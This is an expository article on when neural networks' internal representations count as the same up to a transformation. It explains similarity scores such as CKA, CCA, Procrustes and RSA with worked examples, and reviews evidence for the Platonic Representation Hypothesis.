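# Convergence of neural representations up to a transformation, and whether one shared world model can be read out

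## What does it mean for two networks to represent the world in the same way?

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the list is the activation of one unit in the layer. Training adjusts the weights between the layers until the last one gives good outputs, such as the class of an image or the next word of a text, but nobody specifies what the layers in between should compute. Researchers still often find that these inner layers are similar across networks trained separately, from different random starting weights and sometimes on different data. Some suspect that networks are converging on one shared description of the world. Whether they are depends on what counts as the same description, because two networks can hold the same information in very different lists of numbers.

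In this field, a representation is either a function or a table. The function f maps each input x to the vector f(x) of activations at a chosen layer. The table lists these vectors for N inputs, with one row per input and one column for each of the layer's D units. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as this table. Experiments compare tables, while theorems mostly concern functions. This difference matters because two functions can agree on every input in a table and still differ on untested inputs.

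### A code turned by 45 degrees

Suppose a world contains only a lamp on a rail, with position p and brightness b. Network A has two units, whose activations are p and b. Network B also has two units, but their activations are (p + b)/√2 and (b − p)/√2, which is A's code rotated by 45 degrees.

For a lamp at position 1 with brightness 3, A's activations are (1, 3) and B's are (2.83, 1.41). Both variables can be recovered from B's activations. The position is the first activation minus the second, divided by √2, and the brightness is their sum divided by √2. But no single unit of B represents either variable. The first unit's activation is also 2.83 for a lamp at position 3 with brightness 1, so that activation alone doesn't distinguish a bright lamp on the left from a dim one on the right.

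The rotation also leaves the output unchanged. If the next layer has to compute 2p + b, it uses the weights 2 and 1 in A, and 2.12 and −0.71 in B, and both give 5 for the first lamp. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) makes the same point with a few lines of code that rotate a hidden layer, rotate the weights that read it the opposite way, and check that the output has not changed. The cancellation is exact for a plain multilayer network. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, it is generally only approximate, because normalisation steps with a separate learned gain for each coordinate do not commute with every rotation.

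Real units are also less arbitrary than the lamp analogy suggests. Many networks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which treats the unit axes differently from all other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) argues that single units look special because of this choice of function. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tested language models directly by measuring how well the axes of one model line up with those of another while gradually rotating them. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference, and if they matched perfectly, no other choice of axes would do better. In essentially every comparison, the models' own axes lined up better than randomly rotated ones but worse than the best possible alignment. The axes of trained networks therefore seem only partly arbitrary, even though the algebra permits any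 rotation.

### "The same up to" a class of transformations

A transformation class is a set of maps, such as rotations, under which two representations count as the same. Four classes matter most, and each contains the one before it.

| Class | What it permits | Example: (p, b) becomes | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed permutations | Reordering units and flipping signs | (b, −p) | One variable per unit, distances, angles |
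| Orthogonal maps | Rotations and reflections | ((p + b)/√2, (b − p)/√2) | Distances and angles |
| Invertible linear maps | Any reversible mixing by weighted sums | (p + b, b) | Straight lines and midpoints |
| Smooth invertible maps | Any smooth distortion with a smooth inverse | (p, b + p²) | Which inputs have different codes, and continuity |

In the linear example, a step of 1 in position still has length 1, but a step of 1 in brightness now has length 1.41. So if we treat codes related by a linear map as the same, the question of which of two lamps is nearer to a third has no fixed answer. The map in the smooth example doesn't preserve straight lines either. Lamps of equal brightness lie on a straight line in A's code, and the map bends that line into a parabola. Comparisons often also allow all vectors to be shifted by the same constant, which researchers remove by centring the data,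 and rescaled by the same factor.

Each of these classes is a group, meaning that it contains the identity map, the inverse of every map in it, and the composition of any two. These properties make sameness consistent. If one map in the group carries a first representation to a second, and another carries the second to a third, then some map in the group carries the first to the third. The group therefore divides all representations into equivalence classes, whose members differ only by permitted maps. "A and B are the same up to rotation" means that they lie in the same equivalence class under rotation, though they are not the same up to signed permutation.

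Allowing a larger class of transformations weakens the claim that two networks represent the world in the same way. If every invertible map is allowed, however irregular, any two networks count as the same as long as each gives different codes to different inputs, whatever they have learned. The right class also depends on the case. Klabunde and colleagues mention word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark". Treating these embeddings as equivalent under rotation would ignore the meaning of the axes, which is what makes them useful.

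A quantity is invariant to a class of maps if none of them changes its value. Han gradually rotated the table of vectors from an 896-coordinate layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B and compared it with the original. The sum of squared differences between the two tables rose to about 700,000, while centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score built from inner products between the vectors of different inputs, stayed at its maximum to machine precision. A perfect score therefore establishes only that two layers are the same up to the maps that the score ignores. It doesn't establish that the layers are interchangeable, because CKA takes no account of the weights that act on the layer's output. When Han restored the inner layers of a damaged model to a CKA of about 0.99 with the original, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, remained 100 to 10,000 times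 worse.

### Agreement between models and agreement with the world

Training can leave this freedom because the data may not determine a model's parameters. In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data would determine them. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) starts from the cases where this fails. It treats two settings of a model as equivalent if they give the observations exactly the same distribution, in which case no amount of data can distinguish them. In the lamp example, if position and brightness vary independently, each with the same bell-shaped distribution around zero, a plot of many lamps is a round cloud that stays the same when turned by 45 degrees. Someone who sees only what the lamps produce, and makes no other assumptions, cannot tell whether A's coordinates or B's generated the data.

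A representation is identifiable up to a class of maps if any two optimal solutions of the training problem differ only by a map in that class. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often treated as one. Here f and f′ denote the representations from two optimal training runs, and u denotes the latent variables, the unobserved quantities such as position and brightness that generated the data.

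- Statistical identifiability: for every such pair, some map h in the class makes f equal to h applied to f′, up to an error ε.
- Structural identifiability: for every such f, some map h in the class makes h applied to f equal to u, up to an error ε.

With no error, the structural property implies the statistical one. If one permitted map takes f to u and another takes f′ to u, then applying the first and then the inverse of the second takes f to f′. The converse fails because two runs can agree on something that is not u. Some ambiguity remains even in the best case. Nelson and colleagues treat signed permutations as generally impossible to resolve, because no fact about a scene determines whether its horizontal coordinate should run left to right or right to left, or whether it should come first in the list.

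Experiments that compare retrained copies of a model provide evidence only about the statistical property. Nelson and colleagues looked for the map that best carries the vectors of one copy of Pythia-160M, a small language model, onto those of another copy trained separately. The average error, as a share of the width of the whole cloud of vectors, was 0.219 with the best permutation, 0.150 with the best rigid map and 0.131 with the best linear map. Some of that decline is automatic, because a larger class of maps can never fit worse on the data used to fit it. Still, the two copies are clearly closer to sharing a geometry than to sharing units.

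In the lamp world, networks can all represent scenes in the same way and still be wrong. Suppose that in every training scene the lamp is brighter the further right it stands, so that b always equals p. Every training run might then produce a network that represents only the sum p + b. The networks' representations would match perfectly, but they would all assign the same number to the bright lamp on the left and the dim one on the right.

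Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, where random choice among the wrong answers would give a third. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures. Part of this agreement could arise because some wrong answers are tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrected for that by using the other models in its sample of 38 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the pairs whose free-form texts were most alike by a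 compression measure, and still 0.086 among the least alike. Both studies examined outputs, not inner layers, but Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations may be the cause, in which case models that converge can share errors as well as knowledge.

### World models and readouts

The claim that networks share a "world model" needs a definition of that term, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) observes that no precise one is in common use. In work on planning and control, a world model predicts how an environment changes and how the change depends on an agent's actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it this way. Research on the insides of networks often uses a weaker definition, under which a network only has to encode the current state of the world.

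Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, make the second meaning testable and leave actions aside. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's camera turns a living room into an image, and a network turns the image into activations. A simplified state, the robot's position on a floor plan, also describes the room. The activations contain a world model if some function g maps them to the same simplified state obtained directly from the room.

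The function g must come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear maps or the value of a single unit. Otherwise a layer that merely copied the image would pass, because g could contain an entire vision system. To call a world model learned, Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can find the state in the raw input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of geography and social relations, so finding that picture in a network fed such counts would be little evidence that the network had learned it.

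Whether two networks both pass the test also depends on how simple g must be. Both A and B have a model of the lamp's position if g can be any linear map, but only A has one if g can depend on just one unit.

A function like g is a readout: it takes activations and returns a statement about the world, such as a number, a label or a sentence. Li and colleagues give a simple example, a single unit in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, whose activation tracks whether the reviewer is pleased. Activation oracles are much more complex readouts. They are language models that answer questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle's prompt contains the layer's number, a question, and placeholder positions where the researchers inject the activation vectors. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026),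 the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads, so it starts with the same axes as that model. A readout made for one model does not have this advantage when applied to another. For example, the readout "position is the first unit" is correct for A, but for B it gives the lamp's position as 2.83 when the true position is 1.

### What can be read without anchors

Science settled a similar problem for temperature scales. A relation between temperature readings describes the objects themselves only if it holds under every permitted change of scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and the first is no longer twice the second. Ratios of temperature differences,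 however, stay the same. The rise from 10 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and this is also true when the temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit.

A network's representation is constrained by the data, the assumptions, and any anchors, which are inputs whose true labels or whose counterparts in another model are known. The transformations that these constraints still allow are the residual freedom. Without anchors, a quantity has a unique readout only if it is invariant under the residual freedom. Otherwise, some allowed transformation changes its value, so two representations can fit all the evidence equally well and give different values.

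In the lamp example, where rotations are the residual freedom, the distance between the codes of two scenes is the same in every equivalent solution. The two lamps from before are 2.83 apart in both A and B. The statement "this lamp is at position 1" does not stay true under rotation. Xi and Bloem-Reddy illustrate the practical consequence with two laboratories that fit the same generative model to the same data and arrive at different but equivalent solutions. If both laboratories set the latent variables to the same values and generate an observation, the two observations generally differ. For example, if one laboratory has A's coordinates and the other has B's, the setting (1, 3) means position 1 and brightness 3 in the first, and position −1.41 and brightness 2.83 in the second. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a task identifiable when all equivalent solutions give the same answer, so a model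 can be good enough for some tasks even if it leaves a lot of freedom.

The position can still be read out from B. A researcher who knows the true positions and brightnesses of a few suitable lamps can fit a linear readout to B as easily as to A. These lamps serve as anchors, providing information that the activations alone could not.

The residual freedom can also be wider than any class in the table. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) proves that, for networks judged by their predictions, a property of the representation follows from the predictions exactly when every admissible network with those predictions has that property. Sevetlidis then adds a coordinate to the representation, say the colour of the lamp, and lets the next layer ignore it. Every prediction stays the same, but the colour can now be read from the representation.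 We therefore cannot tell from predictions alone whether a network represents the colour, unless something rules out the extra coordinate. A limit on the layer's width, an assumption about how later layers use the representation, or a direct measurement of the activations could do this.

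## What does each similarity score ignore?

A similarity score turns two tables of activations for the same inputs into one number. The order in which a network's units are listed is arbitrary, so the number should not depend on it. Most scores also ignore much larger changes, such as rotations. Each score's formula determines which class of transformations it ignores. The same pair of networks can therefore match perfectly under one score and poorly under another without contradiction, because the two scores ignore different transformations.

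A small example shows the differences. Let X and Y be the tables of two networks. X has two units and four inputs, whose vectors are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its columns already average zero, so they need no centring. We make two altered copies of X. The rotated copy is X turned by 45 degrees, like the lamp code of network B. The squeezed copy is X with its first axis halved, which gives (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both copies keep all the information in X.

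### Scores that compare whole spaces

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller network has no directions left. The score is usually the average of these correlations. An invertible linear map changes only the weights needed to form the sums, so the CCA score is 1 for both copies. *SVCCA* and projection-weighted CCA are variants that discard or give less weight to directions with little influence on the activations.

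Linear CKA starts from pairs of inputs instead of pairs of units. For each network, it takes the inner product of the activation vectors for every pair of inputs, which gives a square table with one row and one column per input. It then computes the cosine between the two tables. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed the score for neural networks and showed that the same number can be computed from products between units: ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. For X and the squeezed copy, YᵀX has 4 and 2 on its diagonal, XᵀX has 8 and 2, and YᵀY has 2 and 2. CKA is therefore (16 + 4) / (√68 × √8), or about 0.86. For the rotated copy it is 1, because rotation preserves inner products.

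The orthogonal Procrustes distance belongs to the same family. It is the misfit that remains after scaling both tables to the same overall size and rotating or reflecting Y to bring it as close as possible to X. The distance is 0 for the rotated copy and 0.32 for the squeezed one.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the dissimilarity between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists, often by rank. Four inputs give six pairs. In X, the two horizontal points are 4 apart, the two vertical points are 2 apart, and the four mixed pairs, each with one horizontal and one vertical point, are 2.24 apart. In the squeezed copy, the vertical points are still 2 apart but the mixed pairs are only 1.41 apart, so the closest pair has become one of the two farthest. The rank correlation between the lists is exactly 0, while CKA is 0.86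 and CCA is 1 for the same change. What RSA ignores also depends on how dissimilarity is measured. RSA ignores every rotation if it uses Euclidean distances, but not if it uses correlations taken across units, because those subtract each input's average activation and so treat one direction of the space differently from the others.

Mutual nearest neighbours ignores even more of the geometry. It finds each input's k nearest neighbours in each network, counts how many appear in both sets, divides by k and averages over inputs. With k = 2, the squeezed copy scores 0.75 because the two vertical points are no longer among each other's two nearest neighbours. The score would not change if two distant clusters of inputs moved even farther apart.

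### Scores that compare units

The rotated copy gets the maximum value on the scores above. A stricter score pairs each unit of X with one unit of Y and averages the correlations of the pairs, using the pairing with the highest average. Each unit in the rotated copy has a correlation of 0.89 in absolute value with the horizontal unit of X and 0.45 with the vertical one, so either pairing gives an average of about 0.67. The squeezed copy scores 1 because halving a unit's activations does not change its correlations. If the score uses distances between units instead of correlations, squeezing also affects it.

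One-to-one pairing requires networks of equal width. Pairing each unit of X with its most similar unit in Y, even if several share the same partner, removes this requirement but ignores any unit of Y left without a partner. Suppose one network has a single unit for the lamp's position, another has a single unit for its brightness, and a third has both units. Each small network matches the large one perfectly, though the small ones have nothing in common if position and brightness vary independently. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) solves this by spreading each unit's weight over the units of the other network. All units of X distribute equal total weights, and all units of Y receive equal totals. Half the weight of the lone position unit must then go to the brightness unit, so its score with the large network falls from 1 to 0.5. When the widths are equal, the best soft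 matching is an ordinary one-to-one matching.

Subtracting a similarity score from 1 does not always give a true distance, as the same three networks show. If position and brightness have equal variance, CKA is 0.71 between each small network and the large one, and 0 between the small ones. With 1 − CKA as the distance, the small networks are 1 apart, but their distances to the large one add up to only 0.58. This violates the triangle inequality, on which many clustering methods rely.

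*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by defining the distance between X and Y as the smallest value of ‖X − YT‖ over all T in G, where G is a chosen group of linear maps that preserve lengths. The inverse of every map is also in G, so aligning Y to X gives the same distance as aligning X to Y. Because the maps preserve lengths, the distance between two networks is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If G contains only permutations, the result is one-to-one matching, and if it contains all orthogonal maps, the result is the Procrustes distance.

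A distance that ignores rotations also ignores all invertible linear maps if each table is whitened first, which means replacing its units with uncorrelated combinations that have equal variance. Kornblith and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of the original table becomes a rotation of the whitened one. Whitening is needed because linear maps do not generally preserve lengths, so they cannot serve as G directly.

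The table defines the scores. ‖M‖* is the sum of M's singular values, and Q is a whitened table with columns of length 1. A perfect match scores 0 in the Procrustes row and 1 in all other rows. The scores for the rotated and squeezed copies use Euclidean distances for RSA, absolute correlations for the unit matchings, and k = 2 for neighbours, with ties broken the same way in both networks.

| Score | Formula | Changes it ignores | Blind spot | Rotated | Squeezed |
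|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖* / number of units in the smaller network | All invertible linear maps | How much variance each direction has | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Orthogonal maps, overall scale | Unit axes; directions with little variance | 1 | 0.86 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | Minimum of ‖X − YR‖ over orthogonal R, both tables scaled to size 1 | Orthogonal maps, overall scale | Unit axes | 0 | 0.32 |
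| RSA | Rank correlation of the two lists of pairwise dissimilarities | Orthogonal maps, overall scale, anything else that keeps the order of the dissimilarities | Unit axes; how large the dissimilarities are | 1 | 0 |
| One-to-one matching | Maximum over pairings of the mean correlation of paired units | Reordering, sign and scale of single units | Information that both networks have but mix differently | 0.67 | 1 |
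| Soft matching | Maximum of Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ), with equal row totals and equal column totals in P | As for one-to-one matching, also across different widths | As for one-to-one matching | 0.67 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Mean over inputs of (shared neighbours / k) | Any map that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours | Arrangement of inputs beyond the neighbourhood | 1 | 0.75 |

### The case against ignoring every linear map

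Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity score should not ignore every invertible linear map, even though the next layer's weights can undo any of them. Their strongest argument is a theorem about networks with at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison. Suppose X and Y are tables of two networks' activations, each with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of p units, where p is at least n and the rows of each table are linearly independent. We can add p − n rows to each table to make square, invertible matrices X′ and Y′. The map A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. A score that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot distinguish X from XA, so it gives X and Y the same similarity to any third network, whatever the two networks have learned.

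Centring makes this happen slightly sooner. With four inputs, centred columns have only three independent directions, so two networks with three independent units each would have a CCA of exactly 1 even if their activations were random numbers. Using many more inputs than units avoids this, but some layers of convolutional networks, the standard image networks of the time, have more units than their training sets have images.

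Their other objection, which applies for any number of inputs, is that CCA gives the same score to two networks that agree only in the directions of largest variance as to two that agree only in the directions of smallest variance. Variance matters because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. A layer trained on X and a layer trained on the squeezed copy would therefore learn at different speeds, though they could express the same functions. Rotating the inputs doesn't change the learning speed if the initial weights favour no direction. The large-variance directions are also similar across networks trained from different starting weights.

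A score that ignores both rotations and the scale of single units must ignore every invertible linear map, because any such map consists of a rotation or reflection, a rescaling of the axes, and another rotation or reflection. A score that also ignored nonlinear invertible maps would be useless. Mutual information, for example, is unchanged by any invertible map, and Kornblith and colleagues point out that it is therefore the same between any two layers of a fully invertible network.

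"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the scores on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, and CCA 1.4 or 10.6 percent, depending on whether the correlations were squared before averaging. The gap largely closed for transformers trained to translate English into German. The squared version of CCA found the right sublayer 88 to 95 percent of the time and linear CKA 74 to 96 percent, depending on where in the sublayer the activations came from.

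### Differences that matter although a score ignores them

The next layer's weights can undo a rotation only if no nonlinear function is applied to each unit first. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative activations with zero. In X, it turns both (−2, 0) and (0, −1) into (0, 0), so no later layer can distinguish these two inputs. In the rotated copy, all four inputs remain distinct after ReLU, as (1.41, 0), (0, 1.41), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0). Yet X and its rotated copy match perfectly under CKA, CCA and the Procrustes distance when these are computed before ReLU.

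Khosla and Williams use the image classifier AlexNet to illustrate what rotation-invariant scores miss. Many units in its first layer detect edges. Randomly rotating the layer leaves hardly any visible edge detectors but doesn't change the scores. In deeper layers of image classifiers, they found the same partial agreement between axes that gradual rotation revealed in language models. The soft matching between two networks declined steadily as they rotated one of them, and this held for different starting weights, different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and different training images (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

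When X and Y vary along the same directions, linear CKA is the cosine between their lists of variances, so a direction with a tenth of the variance has very little effect on the score. Deleting the second axis of X leaves (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), which makes two of the inputs indistinguishable, yet CKA with the original is 0.97. The squeezed copy, which has lost no information, scores only 0.86. The Procrustes distance orders the two changes more sensibly, at 0.46 for the deletion and 0.32 for the squeeze.

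The same thing happens in a real network. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) deleted the principal components of a layer of the language model BERT, starting with those of least variance. It counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models with different starting weights. In the last layer, the CKA difference passed that threshold only after 97 percent of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the layer to recognise the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing gives 50. The Procrustes distance passed its threshold with 85 percent of the components deleted, when accuracy was 70 percent, and projection-weighted CCA with 55 percent deleted, when accuracy was 75 percent.

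CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. If X's vertical unit appears four times instead of once, CKA with the original drops to 0.86, the same as for the squeeze. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can compute the same function with the same essential features and still have a low linear CKA, because rescaled or duplicated features change the weighting. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the usual estimate of CKA is inflated with few inputs, and that this problem grows with a network's width.

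### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, rather than comparing the geometry of the two. Researchers take the layers of network A up to some point and feed their output through a small map into the later layers of network B. They train only the map, then measure how well the combined network does B's task. If it performs about as well as B, A's representation contains the information B's later layers need, in a form the map can convert.

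The map defines the transformation class. The map is usually linear with a constant shift, and in convolutional networks researchers often apply the same linear map at every position of the image. Unlike the maps in CCA, it need not be invertible. In the four-point example, a linear map can turn either the rotated or the squeezed copy back into X, so stitching succeeds. Stitching from X to the version without a second axis also succeeds, because the map can drop that axis. Stitching in the opposite direction fails if the later layers depend on what the axis encoded. A single stitching test covers only one direction, so it cannot establish that two representations are equivalent.

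An ordinary linear regression of B's activations on A's penalises errors by their size, so it can miss a low-variance direction much as CKA does. Stitching instead penalises errors that harm the output, even if they lie in a direction with little variance. But it ignores anything in A that B's later layers don't use. A more flexible map also makes a successful stitch weaker evidence of similarity, because the map may be computing features that A lacks. Li and colleagues require a readout of a world model to be simple for the same reason.

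### Tests against behaviour

Many similarity scores are defensible, so researchers have looked for an external standard to judge them by. Most have chosen behaviour, on the view that a good score should be higher when two networks act more alike.

Ding and colleagues turned this into a procedure. They collected representations that varied in one or two respects, such as depth and starting weights, and took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. Across the others, they measured the rank correlation between distance from the reference and difference in accuracy. When the representations came from different layers of ten BERT models, the correlation on a question-answering task was 0.88 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.76 for projection-weighted CCA. When they varied in how many components had been deleted, projection-weighted CCA came first at 0.87, followed by Procrustes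 at 0.86 and CKA at 0.75. Procrustes was never far behind the best score. But no score did well on the hardest tests, in which models trained from different starting weights were tested on unfamiliar kinds of input. For sentence pairs involving numerical reasoning, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12.

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested whether pairs of vision models with similar representations also give similar answers, comparing individual decisions as well as accuracy. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of 19 models and recorded its answers on 20 sets of images, including stylised pictures, silhouettes, faces and flowers. The correlation between similarity of representations and similarity of answers was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA, 0.53 for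 RSA, 0.30 for linear prediction of one model's activations from another's, and 0.22 for CCA.

CCA did poorly even though the differences it ignores, invertible linear maps, are ones a linear classifier can undo. This is probably because a classifier trained on limited data relies mainly on directions with substantial variance, whereas CCA gives equal weight to the many low-variance directions, which Ding and colleagues think mostly reflect the noise of random starting weights. Bo and colleagues also included untrained networks, which behave very differently from trained ones, and the scores that agreed best with behaviour were also the best at separating the two groups. Soft matching was best at telling convolutional networks from transformers, a difference that hardly affected behaviour. The ranking might therefore change if all the models were well trained. Bo and colleagues acknowledge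 that it might also change for behaviour that depends on a few units instead of a linear combination of all of them.

The broadest comparison so far supports that caution. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 scores on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of their six tests compare scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions, among models that differ only in their random seeds. For three others, they deliberately created differences by training groups of models on partly random labels, on data with misleading shortcuts, or with different amounts of data augmentation. They then checked whether a score rates models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. In the last test, they checked whether similarity declines with the distance between layers.

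No score ranked first in all three domains. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a little-used measure of overlap between nearest neighbours, ranked first for vision. The same score could also do well at a task in one setting and badly in another. When the task was to separate models by how reliable the shortcuts in their training data had been, CKA scored a perfect 1.00 for ResNet18 image models but only 0.38 for BERT models trained on film reviews.

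Most scores remove the overall size of the activations before comparing them, but that size can affect the result. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues tested two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale both tables of activations to the same size. The scaled version scored 0.49 at separating BERT models by how random their training labels had been, and the unscaled one scored 0.86. For a graph network the effect was reversed, with the scaled version correlating at 0.63 with differences in predicted probabilities and the unscaled one at −0.18. So the right transformation class depends on the network and the question, even when the only choice is whether to ignore overall scale.

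### Equal function, unequal geometry

These tests assume that a good score should be high for networks that behave alike. In an earlier survey, Klabunde and colleagues accept only the inference that networks with different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the difference. But different representations need not lead to different outputs. The obvious examples are representations that differ by a rotation or linear map, which suitable scores ignore. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found a less obvious example, which comes from symmetry in the data.

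Their simplest case is a network that encodes a direction on a circle with four units. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction, less to directions further away, and not at all beyond 90 degrees. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and the whole set can be rotated by any angle φ. Subtracting the activations of opposite units gives the stimulus's coordinates along two perpendicular axes, so a linear readout recovers the direction perfectly for every φ. If all directions are equally common, nothing in the task favours one φ over another.

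The geometry nevertheless depends on φ. With stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and φ at 0, each stimulus activates only one unit, and the inner product between the activations for any two stimuli is 0. When φ is 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two units equally, and neighbouring stimuli share a unit, so the inner product between their activations is 0.5. Linear CKA between the two codes on these four stimuli is 0.82. No rotation turns one code into the other, because rotations preserve inner products.

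Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove the general result. They assume that a group of transformations, such as rotations of an image, leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, that the task's correct answers transform along with the inputs, and that the loss is the same for an error and its transformed version. Shifting the encoding and readout together by one of these transformations then leaves the expected loss unchanged. But the table of inner products stays the same for all inputs only if the shift acts on the activations as an orthogonal map, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

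To see whether this happens in trained networks, they trained 1,000 small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it, on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. Each run settled on its own starting angle. Among runs with 15 active units, CKA between two networks fell steeply as their angles diverged (correlation −0.91), but reconstruction error was not detectably related to the angle (correlation 0.03). Someone who saw only the CKA scores would conclude that these networks had learned different things.

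In the circle model, the effect shrinks roughly with the square of the number of units, if each unit keeps responding to the same range of directions. A wide layer can still show the effect, because noisy training or a penalty on activity can leave it with only four distinct preferred directions. The equivalence fails when the task breaks the symmetry, as when upright images have a special meaning. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that CKA changes with image rotation in large pretrained vision models, but upright images may have a special meaning for these models, so they are not clear cases of equal function.

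A stitching test would handle the circle example correctly. Because the readout is linear, a linear map can convert one network's code into activations from which the other network's readout recovers the right direction, even though no linear map reproduces the other code exactly. A geometric score could do the same only if it ignored the symmetry, and building such a score would require knowing the symmetries of the data in advance.

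## In what respect do independently trained models converge?

Researchers have used these scores to test whether networks become more similar as they become more capable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that they do. According to the hypothesis, networks are converging to one statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives, on different data and on different modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text). The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and captions are like shadows of the same events, so a network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same description of them. At least four studies re-examined the evidence in 2026 and reached different conclusions about what is converging.

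Huh and colleagues expect convergence because a representation that serves many tasks must satisfy many constraints, and few representations satisfy them all. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one, and that deep networks tend to find simple solutions. For an idealised world, they derive a common representation from how often events occur together. But a rotated copy of a representation serves the same tasks, needs a network of the same size and is about as simple, so the first three arguments don't determine which class of transformations should relate different networks' representations.

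### Images, captions and a score of 0.16

Huh and colleagues collected 78 vision models and measured how well a linear classifier could solve 19 image classification tasks from each model's representation. They grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and used mutual nearest neighbours to measure similarity within each group, with 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets, an older type of image network, trained on dozens of different image sets, some of them synthetic. If most of the models that solved few tasks were ResNets from this group, differences in their training images may partly explain why they were less similar.

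The results comparing vision and language models are more surprising, because most of the models were trained on only images or only text. A vision model and a language model cannot take the same input, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model, for every combination of a vision layer and a language layer, and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. Language models that more closely matched DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, also did better on common-sense and mathematical questions.

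The alignment reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, which means the two models share on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

They suspected that captions were part of the problem, because a short caption omits most of what a picture shows. To test this, they had a language model summarise long image descriptions at several lengths. The longer the summary, the better the language models' representations matched those of the vision models. This supports their view that two models can agree only as far as their data carry the same information. Some information has no counterpart in the other modality. For example, a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their theoretical argument strictly holds only if every kind of observation preserves all the information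 about the events.

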